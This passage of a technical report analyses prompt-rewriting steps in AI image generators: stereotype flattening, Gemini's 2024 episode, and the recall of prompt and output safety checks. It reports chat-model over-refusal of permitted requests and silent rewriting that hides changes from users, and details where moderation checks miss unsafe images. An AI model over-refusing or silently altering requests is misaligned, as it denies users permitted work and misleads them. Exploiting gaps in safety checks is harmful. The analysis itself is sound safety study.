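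- Some of even the US score is probably random variation between rewrites. Anyone repeating the audit should rewrite the baseline requests twice and measure the distance between the two versions, to see what a score of "no difference" looks like.
- The baseline is in English, so the place and the language change together in 27 of the 31 pairings. A request for "a living room in Finland" in English would separate the two effects.

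### How often the same few words return

Flattening measures whether the translator reuses a small set of words for a place, whatever the topic. For each place, the team listed the words that appeared in the revised prompts but not in the requests, then removed place names and filler. They gave each remaining word a TF-IDF score, which is high when a word is frequent for one place and rare for the others. They counted words in the top quarter of a system's scores as distinctive.

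**prevalence = number of distinctive added words / number of different added words**

**spread = share of revised prompts with at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words**

**flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2**

Suppose a translator adds 1,000 different words for one country, of which 200 are distinctive, and 252 of the 280 prompts contain at least one of the top ten. Prevalence is 0.20, spread is 0.90 and flattening is 0.55.

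Finland in Swedish reached 0.55 with GPT-Image, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three languages on every system. In these most flattened contexts, only 15% to 22% of the added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts. "Snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in prompts on all kinds of subjects. The US, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. Prompts for China and Ukraine contained more distinctive words, but the translators mostly used them only for topics they suited.

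The share of Swiss prompts containing at least one listed word can reach 96% even if far fewer mention a chalet. If each of ten words appeared in only 20% of prompts, independently of the others, 89% of prompts would contain at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The Swiss lists also include "lake" and "village", which are unremarkable on their own.

The averaging is also questionable, because Urman and colleagues say that flattening requires both high prevalence and high spread, but an ordinary average lets one make up for the other. A place that scores 0.20 on one and 0.90 on the other gets the same average as a place that scores 0.55 on both. A geometric mean would give the uneven case only 0.42, so the top positions of Switzerland and Finland depend partly on the formula. Publishing both components avoids the problem.

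Neither measure can identify a stereotype, so the team also read the 20 most distinctive words for each place. Egypt had "pyramid" and "sphinx", and Mexico had "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". Reading the lists also catches errors that don't show up in the scores. "Opus" ranks high for Australia in all three systems, almost certainly because the software treated the "Opera" in Sydney Opera House as the plural of "opus". Imagen's translator used "lederhosen" for French- and Italian-speaking Switzerland, although lederhosen come from Bavaria and Austria.

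The order of the places is broadly similar across the three systems on both measures, so the pattern isn't unique to one translator. But two of the systems are OpenAI's, so this is weaker evidence about the industry than results from three separate companies would be.

Refusal rates also differed greatly between places. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political requests about mainland China, compared with under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. Refused requests leave no revised prompt to analyze.

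### Testing whether the words change the pictures

Between 33% and 46% of the distinctive words in descriptions of the commercial systems' pictures, depending on the system, were already distinctive in the revised prompts. That doesn't show that the prompts were responsible, because an image model might draw pyramids for Egypt anyway. To test this, Urman and colleagues used a replay test:

1. They took the requests for the US, the UK, Australia and India in English, along with the baseline requests.
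2. They generated one picture from each original request and one from GPT-5.4 nano's revision. They did this on two open image models without a rewriting step, FLUX.2 dev and SDXL Lightning (a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL), and kept the settings constant.
3. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, described every picture in detail.
4. They applied the earlier measures to the descriptions and compared how often particular words appeared.

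They used only English because the language of a prompt can bring in stereotypes by itself. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) tested seven image models with prompts such as "a photo of a German person", covering 171 cultural identities in 14 languages. In at least two languages, six of the seven models strongly tended to follow the culture associated with the language instead of the one named in the prompt. *SoS* also examined the text encoders of two models layer by layer and found that the effect grew in the upper layers. The text encoder is therefore a third possible source of a stereotype, and Finnish prompts would have mixed its effect with the translator's.

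With revised prompts, average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 on FLUX.2 dev.

| Country | SDXL Lightning, original | SDXL Lightning, revised | FLUX.2 dev, original | FLUX.2 dev, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.695 | 0.851 | 0.897 | 0.980 |
| India | 0.987 | 1.020 | 1.010 | 1.030 |
| United Kingdom | 0.715 | 0.956 | 0.850 | 1.290 |
| United States | 0.588 | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.636 |

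An average of two shares can't exceed 1, so these scores appear to be the sum of prevalence and spread. They aren't comparable with Finland's 0.55. The UK accounts for about half of the total increase on SDXL Lightning and 80% of it on FLUX.2 dev, so the averages are weak evidence about the other three countries.

The changes in individual words are better evidence. The table gives the share of descriptions that contain each word.

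| Country | Image model | Word | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | FLUX.2 dev | desert | 0% | 14.3% |
| United Kingdom | FLUX.2 dev | jack (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| United Kingdom | FLUX.2 dev | rain | 0% | 8.8% |
| United Kingdom | SDXL Lightning | cobblestone | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| United States | FLUX.2 dev | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| India | SDXL Lightning | unpaved | 6.7% | 0% |

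Each request has one picture from the original prompt and one from the revised prompt, so the test uses only the pairs in which one picture's description contains the word and the other's doesn't. For "rain", there were about 24 such pairs, and in all of them the word appeared in the description of the picture from the revised prompt. If rewriting made no difference, the word would be equally likely to appear with either prompt, and the chance of it appearing with the same prompt in all 24 pairs would be about one in 8 million. The published tests also correct for the number of words examined.

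"Kangaroo" was among the 20 most distinctive words for Australia on FLUX.2 dev only when the translator revised the prompts, and the same was true of "cobblestone" for the UK on SDXL Lightning. These things may still have appeared without revision, as the table shows a few cobblestones did.

India is the main exception. FLUX.2 dev already drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the plain requests, and rewriting added marigolds, rangoli patterns and the Taj Mahal. On SDXL Lightning, rewriting hardly changed markedness (0.775 to 0.780) but removed the unpaved roads, which are arguably also a cliché. The translator replaced some of the image model's stereotypes with different ones, so switching it off would bring the old ones back.

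### What the limits leave standing

The full replay covers four English-speaking contexts and one small translator, and none of the four is among the most heavily flattened. Urman and colleagues added a smaller test on Switzerland. They compared a request in German, French or Italian with the same request in English, and then with GPT-Image's revision of the English version. Changing the language added words like "billboard" and "shrine", which have no obvious connection to Switzerland, while the revision added "fondue" and "lederhosen". This suggests that the effect isn't confined to English-speaking countries, though Switzerland is only one case. For Finland, anyone can read the revised prompts and see that they mention snow, but how much snow an image model would draw there without being told to is unknown.

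OpenAI and Google use different image models from the two in the replay. The experiment shows that GPT-5.4 nano's wording can cause stereotyped pictures, but not how large the effect is in a commercial product. A repeat could run the same pairs on OpenAI's image models through the Image API.

FLUX.2 dev also contains a language model, which serves as its text encoder. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An et al., 2025) compared four image models that process prompts through a language model with four that don't, and found that those with a language model produced less varied groups of people. The two sets of models also differ in size and training, so this doesn't prove that the encoder is responsible. The comparison between original and revised prompts is unaffected, because both go through the same encoder. But the bindis that FLUX.2 dev added for India may come from its encoder's associations,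 so attributing them to the image model doesn't identify which part of it is responsible.

A vision-language model may also miss details in a picture or describe plausible ones that aren't there. The team checked 150 descriptions by hand and found none with an invented cultural detail, though by the usual rule of thumb the true rate could still be as high as 2% (3 / 150). FLUX.2 dev's revised pictures also got slightly longer descriptions, with a median difference of seven words, so any given word was slightly more likely to appear. Neither problem could plausibly explain the Union Jack's rise from 12% to 40%. For small changes, it would be safer to ask people a yes-or-no question about each picture, such as whether it contains a kangaroo.

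The hardest objection to answer is that some of the added detail is appropriate. *CulturalFrames* (2025), a study of images across ten countries, counts unstated cultural expectations among those a good image should meet. Someone who asks for a wedding in India may well expect marigolds without mentioning them. The objection weakens any argument based on markedness alone, because appropriate and inappropriate details both raise that score. It is a much weaker defense of details like a koala beside a politician. An auditor could show people from the place the original request and the added details, and ask which details belong. Urman and colleagues deliberately leave that judgment to the communities concerned.

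### Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people in early February 2024. By the end of the month, users had posted its racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google had paused the feature.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had "tuned" the feature so that a request for football players, or someone walking a dog, would produce a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

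The post says the feature was built on Imagen 2 but doesn't specify what Google tuned. "Tuned" could mean changing the translator's instructions, training either model further, or more than one of these.

Outsiders gave different explanations. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* attributed the problem to the chatbot rewriting prompts. In Time, Margaret Mitchell, who had founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, thought there was "likely a submodule" designed to show darker skin tones. The most direct evidence came from Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, which reported that Peter Gostev, an AI expert, had found a way to make Gemini reveal what it submitted when generating images, and that Google's changes explicitly added ethnicities. Some users also asked for a sign without giving its text, and reported that the words added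 to their prompts appeared on it.

This makes rewriting the most likely source of at least some of the added diversity. It doesn't rule out that Google had also trained Imagen 2 to vary the people it drew, or explain the refusals. Outsiders also had trouble confirming what Gemini did. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* reports failing to reproduce some users' claims, and mentions journalists who said that Gemini had refused to draw either Black or white people.

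Researchers could have settled most of this with the revised prompt behind a picture of the soldiers and a set of pictures that Imagen 2 made from the unrevised request. DALL-E 3's handling of diversity was easier to examine because its revised prompts were visible. In the data from Urman and colleagues, its translator turned "a family" into an East Asian mother, a white father, and three children who are Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. A user may or may not want that picture, but anyone can see that the revised prompt specified those details.

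The episode also shows a weakness in a common rule. In 2022, Maginative recounts, OpenAI introduced a similar technique for DALL-E that applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". Taken literally, the rule also applies to a request for a German soldier in 1943, which doesn't mention race either, even though the date and the army largely indicate the soldier's race. A translator has to distinguish details the user left open from those the user didn't need to state.

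### Matching the repair to the source

| Finding | Where to make the repair | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The revised prompt names the trait, and the trait disappears with the original request | Translator | Allow only additions that the request implies |
| The revised prompt doesn't name the trait, but the trait is more common with it | Translator | Find and remove the cue, such as the suit and briefcase |
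| The trait is just as common with the original request | Image model | Retrain on more varied pictures; until then, specify the trait in the revised prompt |
| The trait appears only when the prompt is in a particular language | Text encoder, or the translator | Train the encoder on that language, or translate the description and leave quoted text alone |
| Nobody can read the revised prompt | Not yet known | Get the revised prompts before changing either model |

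When the translator is the source of the stereotype, changing its instructions is easy, and repeating the audit's measurements can show whether the change worked. For Finland, the share of prompts containing "snow" or "pine" should fall, especially for topics such as advertising and politics. Banning the words outright would be a poor fix, since some requests call for a winter forest.

Correcting an image model through its prompts is less reliable. Baum and Villasenor found that adding "diverse and representative" to a prompt produced pictures of more varied people. But when they asked DALL-E 3 for "a group of rich people", a request that could lead the translator to add "diverse", slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed much variety.

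Park and colleagues compared several corrections on Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, two image models that use a language model as the text encoder. Developers of such models can give the encoder a built-in instruction on how to interpret prompts. The scores below measure how far the people pictured in various occupations were from an even mix of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, on a scale from 0 (an even mix) to 1 (the greatest possible skew).

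| Change | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| Remove the built-in instruction | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Use one fixed instruction to be fair | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewrite the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| Write a new instruction for each request | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed instruction made both models slightly worse. Rewriting the user's prompt barely helped, perhaps partly because the rewrite can add variety to the settings instead of the people. In the published example, it turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings". In the best method, the language model considers which stereotypes a request might trigger and then writes an instruction for that request. This takes about 1.6 seconds. Most of the skew still remains, so a developer who wants to remove it will probably have to retrain the image model.

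This method varies whatever the user left unspecified, which is close to the rule that fails for the soldiers. The main benchmark covers occupations and scores an even mix as ideal, so a good score wouldn't reveal that failure. Baum and Villasenor's examples of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo would be a useful addition, because a realistic picture of either city wouldn't show an even mix.

After any repair, the developer should rerun the same pairs of original and revised prompts, along with some requests where the trait belongs. A ski slope in Finland should still have snow, and a visit to Giza should still have pyramids. If the repair removes those as well, it is too broad.

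## Placing safety checks before and after the image model

Correcting a stereotype means changing how often something appears in the pictures. Some content is unacceptable even once, such as a sexual image of a real person or working instructions for a weapon, so companies also need checks that can stop a single request. They can put these checks in the translator, before the image model, or after it. Each position gives a check different evidence, and an early check changes which cases reach the later ones.

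### Where a rule can act

| Point | What it has to go on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translator refuses | The whole conversation | How the picture would have turned out |
| Translator rewrites the request into a permitted one | The whole conversation | Anything the image model adds to the new prompt |
| Check on the prompt | The text of the request or the revised prompt | Meaning that depends on an uploaded picture, and anything the image model adds |
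| Check on uploaded images | The user's pictures | What the user wants done with them |
| Check on the finished picture | The picture itself | Whether the person shown is real, and what the picture is for |

A user might upload a photo of a colleague and ask for a realistic picture of that person being arrested. The translator has access to the conversation, which may show whether the picture is a prop for an amateur film or part of a quarrel. The revised prompt describes two police officers and someone in handcuffs, which would be fine in a crime drama, and the upload is an ordinary portrait. The finished picture looks like a real news photo, but nothing in it proves that the person exists. The problem is clear only when a check considers the photo and the request together. OpenAI lists this kind of combined analysis among its safeguards for Images 2.5.

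Checks on uploads can be strict enough to rule out harmless uses. When OpenAI introduced image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it didn't allow edits to realistic pictures of children, so a parent couldn't have turned a child's photo into an astronaut portrait. OpenAI enforced this with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognized 97% of the realistic images of children. But only 80% of the images it labeled as children showed a child, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. Some young-looking adults therefore couldn't have edited their own photos.

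Only a check on the finished picture can catch a violation that appears in neither the request nor the revised prompt, such as gore that the image model adds to a harmless battle scene. This check also has to read text inside the picture. In April 2026, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 reported that a bioweapons expert had found a few generated images, such as infographics, accurate enough to potentially help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI responded with a biology policy for images. It used 772 images of this kind to test the safety model that enforces the policy and found that the model performed comparably to its checks on text, but published no figures.

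Checking the output takes time, which is a problem if the user is already watching. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how the video company Runway handles this when it streams video as the model generates it. Runway checks the user's input first, then scans frames during the stream and ends the stream if it finds a problem. It checks the whole video again before the user can download or share it, because a frame that looks fine alone may be harmful in context.

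A series of still pictures can have the same problem. OpenAI also uses AI models and people to review past conversations for signs of biological misuse, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern. This review comes too late to block pictures the user already has, but it can find a pattern that no check on a single picture would reveal.

### The April 2026 test of Images 2.0

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 in two modes. Instant mode generates a picture without extended reasoning. Thinking mode reasons about the request first, can search the web, and is trained to turn prohibited requests into safe ones, which OpenAI calls safe completions. Thinking mode is therefore a useful test of how rewriting a request affects the checks that follow.

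OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce prohibited images. Another AI model judged each resulting image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the image broke the policy. It then measured the recall (the share of violating images caught) of two checks, one at the prompt stage and one on the finished image. The number of prompts equals the number of instant-mode images, so OpenAI apparently generated an image for every prompt and then worked out which ones each check would have blocked.

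The published totals are enough to calculate how far the two checks overlapped.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Recall of the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
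| Recall of the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |

The recall figures make thinking mode look much less safe, since its checks missed one violating image in eight, compared with one in 25 in instant mode. But thinking mode produced far fewer violating images to begin with. What matters to the public is how many unsafe pictures the system would have shown:

**unsafe share shown = share of images that break the policy × (1 − combined recall)**

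instant mode: 22.0% × 3.9% = 27 / 3,112 ≈ 0.87%

thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% = 58 / 6,944 ≈ 0.84%

Violating images got past the checks at almost the same rate with and without thinking mode. Thinking mode cut the share of violating images to less than a third of its level without thinking, but the share of those images that the checks missed more than tripled.

In the test, instant mode showed 27 unsafe images. It would have shown 87 without the prompt check, or 156 without the image check. The prompt check has the lower recall, but it can stop a request before the company pays to generate a picture.

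### Why rewriting lowers the recall of later checks

Suppose a set of prompts produces 100 unsafe images, 80 of them blatant and 20 borderline. A check catches 95% of the blatant images and half of the borderline ones, for a total of 86. Adding a translator that rewrites the most obvious requests prevents 70 of the blatant images and 5 of the borderline ones. That leaves 10 blatant and 15 borderline images, of which the same check catches 17 on average. The check's recall falls from 86% to 68% even though the check hasn't changed, while the number of unsafe images it misses falls from 14 to 8.

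OpenAI similarly explains the difference between the modes by saying that thinking mode turns adversarial requests into safe ones, which leaves far fewer violating images. The example suggests that the remaining images are also harder to check, because the cases that are easy for the translator are probably easy for the checks too.

OpenAI's results, though, are less encouraging than the example in one respect. Instant mode produced 685 violations in 3,112 images, and 27 got past both checks. At thinking mode's rates, the same number of images would include about 208 violations, and 26 would get past both checks. Rewriting therefore prevented about 477 violating images for every 3,112 generated, but the checks would have blocked nearly all of them anyway, so the number shown fell by only one.

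Rewriting may still be worthwhile, because the user gets a permitted picture instead of an error and the system depends less on the checks. If both checks failed completely, instant mode would show violating images for 22.0% of these prompts and thinking mode for 6.7%. But these results don't support the claim that adding a rewriting step makes the whole system's output safer.

Unlike instant mode, thinking mode also does research and planning, which could lead to some convincing violations that instant mode wouldn't have produced. These would offset a real benefit from rewriting. Comparing the two modes prompt by prompt would help show whether this happened, but OpenAI published only totals.

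The prompt check's recall fell by 29 points and the image check's by only 10. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the prompt check read the user's words or a rewritten version. If it read the rewritten version, milder wording may have caused some of the drop by leaving less evidence in the text, even when the picture still broke the policy. Giving the check both versions would avoid this. Wording is a weaker explanation for the image check's drop, so the remaining pictures were probably harder cases.

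### Whether the two checks miss the same images

Two checks are most useful when they fail on different images. If their failures were independent, their combined recall would be:

**combined recall = 1 − (1 − prompt recall) × (1 − image recall)**

instant mode: 1 − 0.228 × 0.127 ≈ 97.1%, compared with 96.1% measured

thinking mode: 1 − 0.522 × 0.231 ≈ 88.0%, compared with 87.5% measured

In instant mode, the two checks together missed 27 images, while independent checks would have missed about 20. The prompt check caught 78% of the images that the image check also caught, but only 69% of those that the image check missed, so the two share some weaknesses, though the difference is barely statistically significant. In thinking mode, they missed 58 images, about the same as the 56 that independent checks would have missed.

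This is a good result for OpenAI, because two checks that enforce the same company's policy could easily have missed the same unsafe images. If the prompt check had caught only images that the image check also caught, combined recall in instant mode would have been 87.3%, and the system would have shown more than three times as many unsafe images.

However, a company shouldn't multiply miss rates like this to predict the effect of a third check. The calculation works only if the third check's failures are also independent, and images that two checks have already missed are likely to be unusually hard to catch. The company has to test the third check on those images.

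### What the test leaves out

OpenAI designed the prompts to cause violations, so the rate of 0.87% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users receive unsafe pictures. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure how the system performs against people who change their approach after a refusal.

Thinking mode produced so few violations in its first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. This gives a better estimate of recall on these prompts, but the 6,944 images contain less information than 6,944 different prompts would. If a prompt produces one undetected violation, it is more likely to produce another. A standard approximation for the effect is:

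**effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]**

Here n is the number of images, m is the average number per prompt (2.23 in this case), and ρ is the correlation between results from the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the 6,944 images are equivalent to about 4,300 independent ones. If repeating a prompt always gives the same result, they are equivalent to 3,112. Even if every image were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two modes would be about 0.4 percentage points, nearly half as large as the rates themselves. It is therefore safer to conclude that there is no clear difference between the modes than that they are equally safe.

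The total of 6,944 also isn't a multiple of 3,112, so some prompts seem to have counted more often than others. If OpenAI mostly repeated prompts that had already caused violations, the results overstate thinking mode's rate of unsafe images. The system card doesn't explain how OpenAI chose which prompts to repeat.

The AI grader is another source of error. If it misses a violation, the image counts as safe, whether or not the checks would have caught it. If the grader and the checks miss the same kinds of violations, the checks' recall will look higher than it is.

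The biggest omission is how often the checks block harmless requests. OpenAI counts an output as safe if the picture complied with the policy or if a check blocked it, so a system that blocked everything would score 100%. OpenAI reports 4 billion images a week, and at that volume, wrongly blocking even 0.5% of harmless requests would affect about 20 million a week. To choose a sensible threshold for a check, a company needs to measure both its recall and how often it blocks harmless requests that resemble prohibited ones, such as a request for a medical diagram or a war memorial.

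### Images 2.5 and 2.6

OpenAI's September 2026 card for Images 2.5 more directly reports the share of unsafe pictures shown. It compares two new models, Sunburst and the faster Flare, with Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts.

| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Flare | Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| Safe picture generated | 75.2% | 79.4% | 77.0% |

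Both new models generated safe pictures significantly more often than Images 2.0, but the differences in how often users were shown unsafe pictures could be due to chance. The results are therefore good evidence that the image models improved, but not that fewer unsafe pictures reached users.

Images 2.0 scored 1.64% in the September test, compared with 0.87% in instant mode in April. This difference doesn't establish that the model became less safe, because the two tests may have used different prompts, graders or versions of the checks. OpenAI also limits its findings to the test set and configurations it used. Comparing the April figure for Images 2.0 with the September figure for Sunburst would show an increase from 0.87% to 1.09%, but the direct comparison in September shows a decrease from 1.64% to 1.09%.

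The rate also varies widely by type of content. The last column of the table below gives an estimate of the checks' recall for Sunburst, which assumes that every blocked prompt would have produced an unsafe picture.

| Policy area | Safe picture generated | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
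| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The system relies almost entirely on its checks to block sexual content, and they work well. For wrongdoing, the model usually produces something safe, but the checks miss about a fifth of the unsafe outputs. The checks may catch sexual content more reliably because nudity is visible, whereas recognizing a picture that would help someone commit a crime often requires understanding what it explains. Improving the check for wrongdoing would probably do more good than improving the one for sexual content, which has little room to improve.

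Some of the groups are very small. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of 39 prompts. If so, the drop from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with both new models is a difference of one picture.

OpenAI also published a system card for Images 2.6, the version it released in November 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page says the card covers the model's capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance (ways of showing where a picture came from). Scores can change a lot between tests, as they did for Images 2.0, so a reader needs results for both versions on the same prompts to judge whether 2.6 is safer than 2.5.

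### What refusals by the chat model add

OpenAI's March 2025 figures for GPT-4o are out of date, but they cover both unsafe pictures and wrongful refusals. OpenAI ran its tests twice, first with only the checks on the prompt and output, and then with the chat model also allowed to refuse. The system scores 1 for safety if it produces no prohibited pictures, and 1 for avoiding wrongful refusals if it never refuses a permitted request.

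| Source of the prompts | Safety, checks only | Safety, with chat refusals | Avoiding wrongful refusals, checks only | Avoiding wrongful refusals, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers trying to break the rules | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Conversations generated by AI | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the outside testers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. With equal numbers of prohibited and permitted requests, that would add about five wrongful refusals for each unsafe result prevented, and more than eleven on the AI-generated conversations.

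A chat model has to decide whether to refuse a request before the picture exists, so it may refuse one that sounds bad but would have produced a harmless picture. A check on the output could let that picture through. But the conversation may reveal a harmful purpose that the picture doesn't show.

The chat model's refusals hardly changed either score on the realistic scenarios, so the extra refusals mainly affected requests close to the limits of the policy. This is somewhat reassuring for most users, but not for artists, teachers or journalists who regularly work with difficult subjects.

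### Silent rewriting or open refusal

A translator that receives a prohibited request can refuse it or change it into a permitted one without telling the user. For example, a parent might ask for a birthday invitation with a film studio's cartoon mouse on it when the company's rules prohibit copyrighted characters. A refusal leaves the parent without an invitation, even though nearly everything in the request was acceptable. If the translator substitutes an original mouse, the parent gets an invitation that may be good enough.

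Another reason for companies to say nothing about the change is that explaining exactly which rule a request broke could help someone trying to find the system's limits.

The argument against substituting silently is that the user may not notice. A parent will recognize the wrong mouse, but an editor who asks for a picture of a little-known official might publish an invented person under that official's name. Users also can't object to the translator's mistakes if they don't know it changed their request. An evaluator who doesn't know about the change might blame the image model for not drawing what the user requested.

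Silent rewriting also makes wrongful refusals harder to count. If a translator removes or replaces a permitted part of the request, the system still returns a picture, so an ordinary test records no refusal. A fair test would count any such rewrite as a failure.

Microsoft once used a partly visible version of this approach on Azure, rewriting every DALL-E 3 prompt for both safety and quality. The rewriting steered prompts away from public figures, studio characters and harmful content. A content filter then checked each rewritten prompt before the image model received it. Developers could read the rewritten prompt, but their users saw it only if the developers chose to display it.

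Editing the prompt for safety and style in one step made the changes hard to interpret. If a name disappeared from the prompt, a developer couldn't tell whether a safety rule had removed it or the language model had left it out while adding scenery. Recording a reason for each safety change, or separating the two steps, would have solved this.

OpenAI has used both rewriting and refusal to handle requests for artists' styles. Its 2023 instructions for DALL-E 3 had ChatGPT replace recent artists' names with descriptions of their styles. For GPT-4o, OpenAI instead added a refusal when users request an image in the style of a living artist. Refusal is less convenient for users who would have accepted a rough likeness, but it avoids presenting a substitute as the picture they requested.

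The best default is usually to rewrite the request and tell the user. The parent still gets an invitation, along with a note such as "I used an original character instead." The note reveals little that the parent couldn't see from the picture. The argument for secrecy is stronger for a few dangerous subjects, but the system can refuse those requests without giving details. An open refusal is also better when a substitute would be useless, as with a portrait of a particular person.

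Users don't need to be notified each time the prompt is changed only to carry out their request, such as by describing the light in a landscape, but they should be able to read the revised prompt.

### Why the translator can't be the only safeguard

A rule in the translator's instructions doesn't apply to developers who send prompts straight to the image model, as OpenAI allows through its Image API. Their requests don't pass through a chat model that could refuse them or rewrite them to be safer. Any rule that must apply to everyone therefore has to be part of the image service.

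A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Issue*, shows that direct calls still face such checks. A developer requested six pictures from gpt-image-2 through the Image API and received only an error, which gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". The developer had set moderation to "low", and complained that ChatGPT always succeeded with requests that the API blocked.

The developer suspected either that the model was producing bad pictures or that the API's checks were much stricter than ChatGPT's. Rewriting could also explain the difference. If ChatGPT's language model turns an ambiguous request into a clearly harmless one, the image model will produce fewer pictures that an output check blocks, even if ChatGPT and the API use the same check. Sending ChatGPT's revised prompt through the API would help to separate these explanations, but ChatGPT doesn't normally show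 that prompt.

Companies should explain this difference to developers, because an app that calls the image model directly may need its own step for clarifying requests. Without one, its users could face more refusals than ChatGPT's users do when they want the same harmless picture.

Checks in the image service also have a limit, since they work only while the company runs the model. Once it releases the weights, other people can run the model on their own computers, and the company can't require them to keep a translator, a prompt check or an output check. The only remaining control is what the image model did or didn't learn in training. OpenAI filters explicit and other harmful material out of its training data, even though it runs its image models on its own servers. This filtering matters much more for a company that plans to release its weights, and the company has to do it before the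 release.
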